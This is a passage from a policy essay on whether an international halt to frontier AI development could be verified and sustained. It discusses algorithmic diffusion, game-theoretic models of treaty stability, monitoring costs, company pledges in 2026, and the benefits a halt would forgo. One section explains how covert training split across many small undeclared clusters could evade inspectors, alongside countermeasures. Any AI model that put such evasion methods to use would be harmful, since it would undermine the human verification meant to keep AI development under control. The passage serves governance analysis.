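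Any further progress would let more people build what only a few could before. Suppose a frontier model cost a billion dollars to train when the halt began. If methods kept improving tenfold a year, the same model would cost a million dollars after three years, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. At the 2024 rate, the same drop in cost would take between six and seven years. Cheaper chips would make it faster. If H were 8 and the price of computing halved every 24 months, the cost of a given capability would halve every six months.

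So a halt could leave the best AI almost unchanged while more people became able to build it each year. Inspectors would then have more and more places to watch, even if nobody had yet done anything dangerous.

### Training spread over many sites

A covert developer might also split training across many small sites, so that there is no large one to find. In newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites, so the connections between sites can be much slower than if they exchanged updates after every step. A hundred undeclared clusters of sixteen H100s, each of which would look legal by itself, could together complete an illegal training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency.

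According to Barnett, frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on this kind of training. He suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, which would help because the simplest version of the method requires every site to hold the whole model. Governments could also reduce how many chips people may keep undeclared, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise it. Intelligence agencies would have to look for any sites that these measures missed. A network of a hundred secret sites would be easier to detect because each site needs an electricity supply, and the network needs many technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

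### Does diffusion make a halt futile?

If knowledge and chips keep spreading, someone will eventually build superintelligence anyway, and a halt may only ensure that the builder is less careful. Some people conclude that a halt is pointless.

But a covert project that reached the old frontier would only have built something that people could already use under MIRI's draft. To pose a new danger, it would have to go further. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would have taken 100 times the compute of the best model at the start of the halt. A project with 1 per cent of that model's compute would have to make up a factor of 10,000, which would take four years if methods improved tenfold a year. Without a halt, the leading developers would also be increasing their compute about fivefold a year, on the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with better methods,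 that is a fiftyfold gain each year, so they would reach the dangerous system in about 14 months.

On those assumptions, the halt gains nearly three years, even though research hasn't slowed at all. At the 2024 rate it gains about seven. The gain shrinks to about five months if automated research improves methods 100,000-fold a year with or without a halt. This is a strong reason to begin a halt before AI can do most AI research, if there is to be one. (The sums also leave out how governments would respond as a rival caught up.)

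Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years. He also thinks the first years of extra time are the most valuable for alignment research. But he regards the difficulty of policing algorithms as a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades, which is a problem for MIRI, whose researchers think alignment could take that long.

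### Lowering the limit

Governments could respond to better methods by lowering the limit on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Miotti and Wasil in which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year, a limit that was right when set would be ten times too high a year later. Officials would have to set it low enough to allow for the coming year's progress.

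Officials would also need to know how fast methods were improving. Scher and colleagues' draft allows training runs under inspection, and they expect these runs to show roughly how much progress people are making despite the research ban. The runs wouldn't reveal what a covert project had discovered, so officials would have to guess how fast its methods were improving, which is what they would most need to know.

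Governments would eventually have little room left to lower the limits. To cancel out a tenfold yearly gain, they would have to cut the draft's limit to 10^23 FLOP after one year and to 10^22 after two, an amount of training compute that sixteen undeclared H100s could already supply easily. They would also have to cut the limit on undeclared chips from sixteen to one in about 14 months, or in 32 months at the 2024 rate. After that, the rules would apply to every chip of that class. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if one consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

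Slower research would postpone that day, perhaps by decades, but as long as methods keep improving at a steady rate, the formula gives a finite wait for a project with any amount of compute. A permanent ban would therefore have to stop research almost completely, or rely on a minimum amount of compute below which no method works. Such a minimum presumably exists, but nobody knows what it is, and it could be very low, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

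## How long an agreement stays worth keeping

A halt will last only while governments prefer keeping it to breaking it. Two rivals could both fear catastrophe and dislike racing, yet still break the agreement if each expected to do better by racing alone. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when that would happen, and the answer depends partly on how much the rivals fear catastrophe and partly on how quickly each could catch the other cheating.

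### When restraint is the best reply

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country sets the terms of the new world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival sets the terms. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and otherwise the terms end up somewhere between what the two countries would set.

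What your country should do depends on how much it values those outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world on your terms 1, a world on the rival's terms 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your country can then expect the following:

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
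| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | An even chance of 0.5 or 0.2, so 0.35 |

A country does better by holding back if its rival does too, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but it does better by rushing if its rival rushes. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither country would want to change course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, though each could catch a hare alone. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race even though both would prefer to stop.

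*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) works out where one game turns into the other. Let p be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, W the gain from winning with an aligned AI, and D the loss from catastrophe, both compared with a world in which nobody builds it. If the rival holds back, holding back is the better reply when

p > W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make the agreement worth keeping. If the two are equally large, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race, because a country can't lose if its rival isn't racing. But W, the value of winning, could be very large for some people. One reader of the post pointed out that an ageing leader might see fast superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever.

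Carlsmith warns that leaders may also have false beliefs about the risk. A government that didn't believe in the risk would rush no matter what its rival did, and might not even want an agreement under which everyone stopped.

Even two governments that believed in the risk would each need assurance that the other would hold back. With the values in the table, your country should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same. If each government confidently predicts that the other will cheat, both will race and both predictions will come true. Evidence that the rival has stopped would make restraint the sensible choice, even without a threat of punishment.

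Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety whom the same post quotes, thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can fire back if attacked. With superintelligence, Ash argues, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a country that had kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with. This is a good reason not to rely on retaliation, and it means a country would have to discover the breakout and respond before it succeeded.

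### Catching a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time the country would have. Gan imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower in Gan's example would take twelve months to catch up, even though it started only six months behind.

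The reason is that the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, the time it needs is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress, u is roughly 4 and the follower takes about twice the original lead to catch up. If the follower copied nothing, the catch-up time would equal the lead.

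If both countries stop and the follower later restarts in secret, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. This window shrinks during the halt even if both sides obey it. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips for their customers, so that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme launched in the second year would therefore have much more compute than one launched on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, though its AI is still just as far behind.

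Stopping production of new AI chips would remove this cause of the shrinking window. But better methods would still shorten it, and Gan's figures leave out any that researchers discover during the halt.

### What it costs to deter a cheat

Gan's two countries start in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it races alone, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if only the other races. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1, that control of the future is worth another 4, and that the countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both hold back, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

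Much of the difference from Carlsmith's example comes from the assumption about a lone racer. At that example's 50 per cent risk, a lone racer would gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.7 from breaking out, less than the 2.5 from restraint. With Gan's other figures unchanged, breaking out is worth less than restraint once the lone racer's risk passes 34 per cent. Two governments would therefore mainly need reassurance about each other if they believed the risk was above that level, and a reason not to cheat if they believed it was lower.

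Monitoring can supply the reason. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts its programme, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 from mutual racing. If they discover it too late, the cheat gets 3.2. A government that weighs the odds has nothing to gain from cheating if

(chance of discovery × 1.0) + (chance of escape × 3.2) ≤ 2.5

This requires about a 32 per cent chance of discovery, which is surprisingly low. But that chance deters only governments that make this calculation, and one that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. The threat to restart must also be believable. In this example it is, because once another country is racing, a country gets 1.0 by joining in and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

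As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time in which to reach that 32 per cent. At the start of the halt, they can afford to take an average of 31 months to discover a secret programme. After two years, the average has to be 15 months. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to how fast it works, and that each country pays:

| Month of the halt | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What restraint is worth after that cost |
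|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Mutual racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so both gain from the agreement as long as the last column stays above 1.0. The gain falls to zero at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the monitoring would leave both countries worse off than if they had raced.

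### What moves the date

Gan then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
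| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth starting |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half the original cost, the agreement is still worth keeping at month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

Matched safety research makes restraint safer. In Gan's simulations, it lowers the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. That small increase makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, which together add more than six months to the time the agreement stays worth keeping.

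Restraint is harder to keep between near equals. A follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind and does all its own research needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between these two countries could at least begin. By Raschka's count, China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one in early December 2026. If copying mattered as much as in Gan's example, China would need about six months to catch a halted leader, less than the required 6.89 months. But public models are an imperfect guide to what either country has in its laboratories.

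If the countries are exactly equal, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so how long the agreement stays worth keeping depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If that lead is 12 months, the agreement is worth keeping until month 12.4, but if six months would be enough, it is never worth starting.

### How far to trust the dates

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. Several other figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including an 18-month period of very fast progress and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. The project offered those two numbers "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty.

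The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the simulations, to represent what governments might believe. With the simulated risks, racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe at the start of the pause. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Six months of safety research reduce the danger of racing enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement is then worth keeping from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan lowers full-speed development's chance of catastrophe to 25 per cent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

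Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. Gan treats being overtaken as a defeat, but in the simulation a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months and overtakes the leader still loses the later race, because once it is ahead it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. A breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for instance because a country could use it to attack. Gan also analyses only one round of decisions, but governments that expected to keep renewing an agreement would have more to lose by breaking it.

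Cheap monitoring would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, as it is in Carlsmith's, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Diplomats would still have to persuade each government to expect restraint from the other.

The general argument survives all this better than the dates do. If a secret programme can use more compute each year, the others have less time to respond, whatever values one puts on survival and control. This is awkward for supporters of a long halt, since a longer one also does more good. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month one reduces it to 7 per cent. (The second figure assumes that whoever finishes first also removes the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption it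 is 79 per cent.)

### The five-year pause in Plan A

The deal between the United States and China in Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's original example. Gan concludes that whether the deal held would depend on the cost of monitoring, the speed of the response and the terms on safety research.

Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, because they publish their algorithms and China gains a larger share of the world's compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the amount of compute would be about 100 times as large by 2033 as at the start of the deal, and would grow another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI-driven progress about five times as fast. At that rate, progress that would have taken a year at the start would take two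 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also gain a sudden advantage by using methods that researchers had published but the agreement prohibited.

With so little time to respond, restarting a paused programme would be useless. Plan A proposes something faster. American data centres built after the deal would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's new data centres, and both would return to stores of chips that reflected the balance of power before the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim was to return to roughly the situation before the agreement if racing resumed.

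Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres in response, China can expect to lose its own. By the late 2030s it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots that made up most of the physical economy. Forethought calculates that China would also fall further behind in the race, because the return to the old stores of chips would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth of it. Like Gan's threat to restart, this threat deters nobody if the injured country would rather not carry it out. Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That might make the threat believable, but an error in the monitoring could then start a war.

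Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing hardware and letting software improve slowly. That would largely stop Gan's clock, though software improvements are easier for a secret project to steal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of Plan A, defends the opposite choice, arguing that inspectors can watch chips more easily than ideas and that researchers with plenty of compute can use safer methods that need more of it. It still puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20 per cent.

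The same essay reports an estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance within five years would be about 29 per cent.

### How inventions change the game

In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring a halt determines whether governments can agree to one, so working out how to check it can't be left until after they agree. Two governments with the same fears and ambitions can keep a halt for the planned three years if monitoring costs little, for a year and a half at the original cost, and not at all at double that cost. Better diplomacy can't produce an agreement at the doubled cost, because at least one country would do better by refusing to sign.

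So whether this coordination problem has a solution depends partly on technical facts: how fast a follower can catch up, how much extra compute speeds up secret research, and whether inspectors can notice violations in time. A treaty can change some of these facts, for example by limiting chip production. Others depend on what engineers manage to build.

Expense may be a smaller obstacle to verifying an agreement than the need to protect military secrets. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost less than ten billion dollars and add at most 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments can easily afford that if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but notes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to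 prove compliance can endanger a country. A device that detected forbidden training without revealing military secrets could therefore be worth far more to an agreement than it costs.

Harack and colleagues thought that turning such devices into reliable checks on working data centres would take about five years of serious effort. If that work began on the first day of a halt, Gan's original agreement would stop being worth keeping more than three years before the checks were ready. Governments could use cruder checks in the meantime, but the agreement would have a better chance of lasting if engineers started work on the reliable ones before negotiations ended.

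## Whether developers who want to slow down are held back only by rivals

Better monitoring helps a company or government that would like to stop but fears that others would carry on. In 2026 the leading AI companies described themselves in roughly those terms. If rivals were the only thing stopping them, they should already have been taking every step that didn't depend on rivals, and should have gone further once rivals were willing to slow down too. By December the companies had said and done enough to allow a rough test of this.

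### What the companies asked for

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For a pause to mean much, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. The systems for checking all this don't exist yet, and Anthropic promised to help build them.

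The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request was that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. They did not say when the tools should be used. Fortune (2026) described them as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, writing that the companies must coordinate to slow the race and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic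 had both endorsed the statement.

In September Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI development. Anthropic immediately committed to one part of it, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The rest depended on other companies and on governments. Within days Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

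Katja Grace had asked what would stop the heads of the AI companies if they talked and found that they all wanted to pause. In September they came closer to that than ever before, but none of them was asking for a halt. Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause, the employees wanted tools for pacing, and Amodei wanted slower progress. Their conduct can therefore show whether rivals are what prevents a slowdown, but it is weaker evidence about a halt.

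### What they did

OpenAI acted first, mostly in response to problems. In July, Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

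On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, creates no new legal duties and, in Mascellino's account, does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was "a start".

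The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Three weeks later Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic would take by itself. First, it was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the large first training run, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the safety work isn't good enough by January. Second,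 as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

In the usual account of a coordination problem, restraint puts a company at a serious disadvantage if it acts alone, but does it little harm if everyone joins in. It is odd, then, that the joint commitments of 2026 were about testing and oversight, while the steps that actually held back a model came from single companies. This is partly because neither joint document could be enforced, so nobody could have relied on a promise in it to go slower. The companies' main condition, that rivals stop in a way others can verify, has never been met, and it would be unfair to treat a handshake agreement at the White House as meeting it.

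### Could they simply stop?

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have no need to wait before slowing down. In September he told them that they were the frontier and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. He rejected everything they had requested alongside such an agreement. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wanted them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process to replace product liability. He had been ruder in June, when he summed up Anthropic's position as wanting the government "to save us from... you", Outlook Business reported.

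Sacks is right that each company is free to slow down on its own. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic postponed one without needing anyone's permission. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety.

American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, and it is unclear how they would treat one made for safety. Amodei wrote that this makes some useful forms of coordination legally difficult, and that they need government support. Sacks was inviting the companies to make an agreement while refusing to protect them if they did. A law requiring every American developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other. The AI Futures Project suggests that it might make sense to adopt such domestic rules before any deal with China.

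Product liability, which Sacks prefers, makes a company pay for the harm its products do. The European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Liability gives developers a good reason to prevent accidents like July's break-in, where the victim is easy to identify and the damage is limited. It is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing extra, and because nobody could sue after human extinction.

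Favaro and Clark, answering for Anthropic, wrote that the company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front and wouldn't start the wider deliberation they think is missing. The claim about the lead is fairly convincing. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped, its customers could soon buy something as good elsewhere. In Gan's model, a follower takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped, but OpenAI and Google could still copy each other.

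The second half is more doubtful. Some critics want the companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander wrote an essay against this, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies defending it. Defenders can point to September, when the chief executives' burst of agreement came soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. If one resignation helped bring that about, a frontier company that closed down its research would get far more attention. But the Hugging Face breach was also on everyone's mind, so it is hard to say how much the resignation contributed. A company could also do this only once, and afterwards it would have less say in what the others did.

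Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company does more good by staying in the race and setting an example. Anthropic has new hires tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices decided their choice, and he says those companies then take an interest. The evaluators are a decent example of a practice spreading, since OpenAI promised to copy them within days and the accord later called for independent auditors at all six companies. But evaluators take little of a developer's time, and it is too early to know whether anyone will copy a delay.

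### How much is fourteen days?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that outcome by 84 days, or less than three months. He would welcome the extra time if there were no alternative, but he argues that Anthropic could abandon the project.

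Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström recognises, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's researchers can carry on with the previous model. If a new model lets research go *g* times as fast as the old one did, then keeping it out of research for *w* days delays progress by only

w × (1 − 1/g) days

| The new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
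|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

Over six generations, the 14-day waits would delay development by a total of two weeks if each model sped up research by a fifth, and six weeks if each one doubled its speed. The delay is longer when AI speeds up research more, which is when a delay would matter most. The waits also give people a chance to find faults in a model before it helps build the next one. The table doesn't include that benefit, though two weeks is a short time to find faults.

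The postponed training run is a larger sacrifice. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The delay looks smaller from the perspective of the rest of the world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the company lost six weeks and kept that pace for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

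So a company that delays can lose half its lead and give everyone else a few extra weeks at most, or none if its rivals carry on. This is good evidence that the coordination problem is real.

Amodei's numbers also give a rough idea of how much restraint he wants but apparently won't undertake without his rivals. He proposes a federal law that would bind Anthropic and its American rivals to a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days, which is 46 to 76 days less. Häggström thinks this unwillingness is wrong in itself. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. But even a company that accepted this principle would have to ask whether its delay would postpone the disaster or only change who caused it.

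A halt would go far beyond 90 days. Amodei doesn't ask for one, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

### What an enforceable agreement would remove

An agreement with reliable checks would give developers the assurance about rivals that they now lack. If Anthropic could see that OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese developers were waiting 90 days, it would have little reason to stay at 14. The companies' requests for tools make sense on this reading, because nobody can yet provide that assurance across borders.

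AI companies have commercial reasons to keep developing besides fear of rivals. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster one, and a rule that applied to every company would prevent that. But even without competitors, it would want to sell much better products than it does today. Basu reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while also warning investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who pay that price are presumably counting on better models. Companies would have to obey an enforceable halt even if they opposed it, but they could spend heavily to weaken it while governments were drafting it.

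Critics have doubted from the start that Anthropic means what it says. The researcher Gary Marcus said in June that the company wanted people to discuss a pause it didn't plan to take, and that the discussion helped its upcoming listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking.

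Some evidence suggests that small delays aren't bad for business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the postponed training run, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects that racing to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to sell AI. If so, the companies might welcome a modest slowdown partly because they would save money by selling their current models for longer before paying for new ones. That would make a slowdown easier to agree on than a halt, which would also take away the products they hope to sell next.

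Governments won't sign a treaty unless they already share some of the worry, so a treaty can't settle disagreement about the danger. Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI and thinks the companies should police themselves. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. As long as the American government holds that view, the employees who asked for its support in July are appealing to a government that doesn't think the brake is needed. Yet people did change their minds in 2026. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Better evidence about what models do might persuade others, so this part of the problem also depends on research that has yet to be done.

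The parties also disagree about how much restraint they want, and from whom. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Chinese critics called the proposal a Cold War tactic, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to dislike those terms. Amodei compares a speed limit to the missile treaties of the Cold War, which capped the number of weapons but left each side its deterrent. When those treaties were signed, however, both superpowers could already destroy each other. A country that accepts a speed limit while it is behind may get no such protection. Even if verification reassured China that America was keeping to the deal, China might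 still think the deal a bad one.

The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei expects them to find it easiest to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, harder to require tests before models are released, and harder still to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A halt would require more from them than any of these steps.

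In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did, unless he meant only a pause without such assurance. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If every developer had verifiably stopped, the worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear, but the other two reasons would be as strong as before. Amodei could therefore accept a strict limit on how fast the whole industry develops AI and still refuse a halt. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

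## What a halt would cost

Even if every developer kept to a halt, people would lose whatever good the next systems would have done. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A regulator can end a drug's side effects by banning it, and sometimes should, but the patients still have the disease. A halt might likewise remove the danger from superintelligence completely and leave people with problems that a safe superintelligence would have solved. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure" and thinks losing those benefits could be catastrophic if the loss were permanent.

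### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies as well. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but can't expect to live long without it.

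Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would defeat ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, and x were the chance that it killed everyone, launching would raise life expectancy whenever

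(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits are so high partly because the choice is so crude. People could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer, at the cost of more deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom works out the wait that gives the longest life expectancy. The answer depends on the risk at the start and on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

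| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
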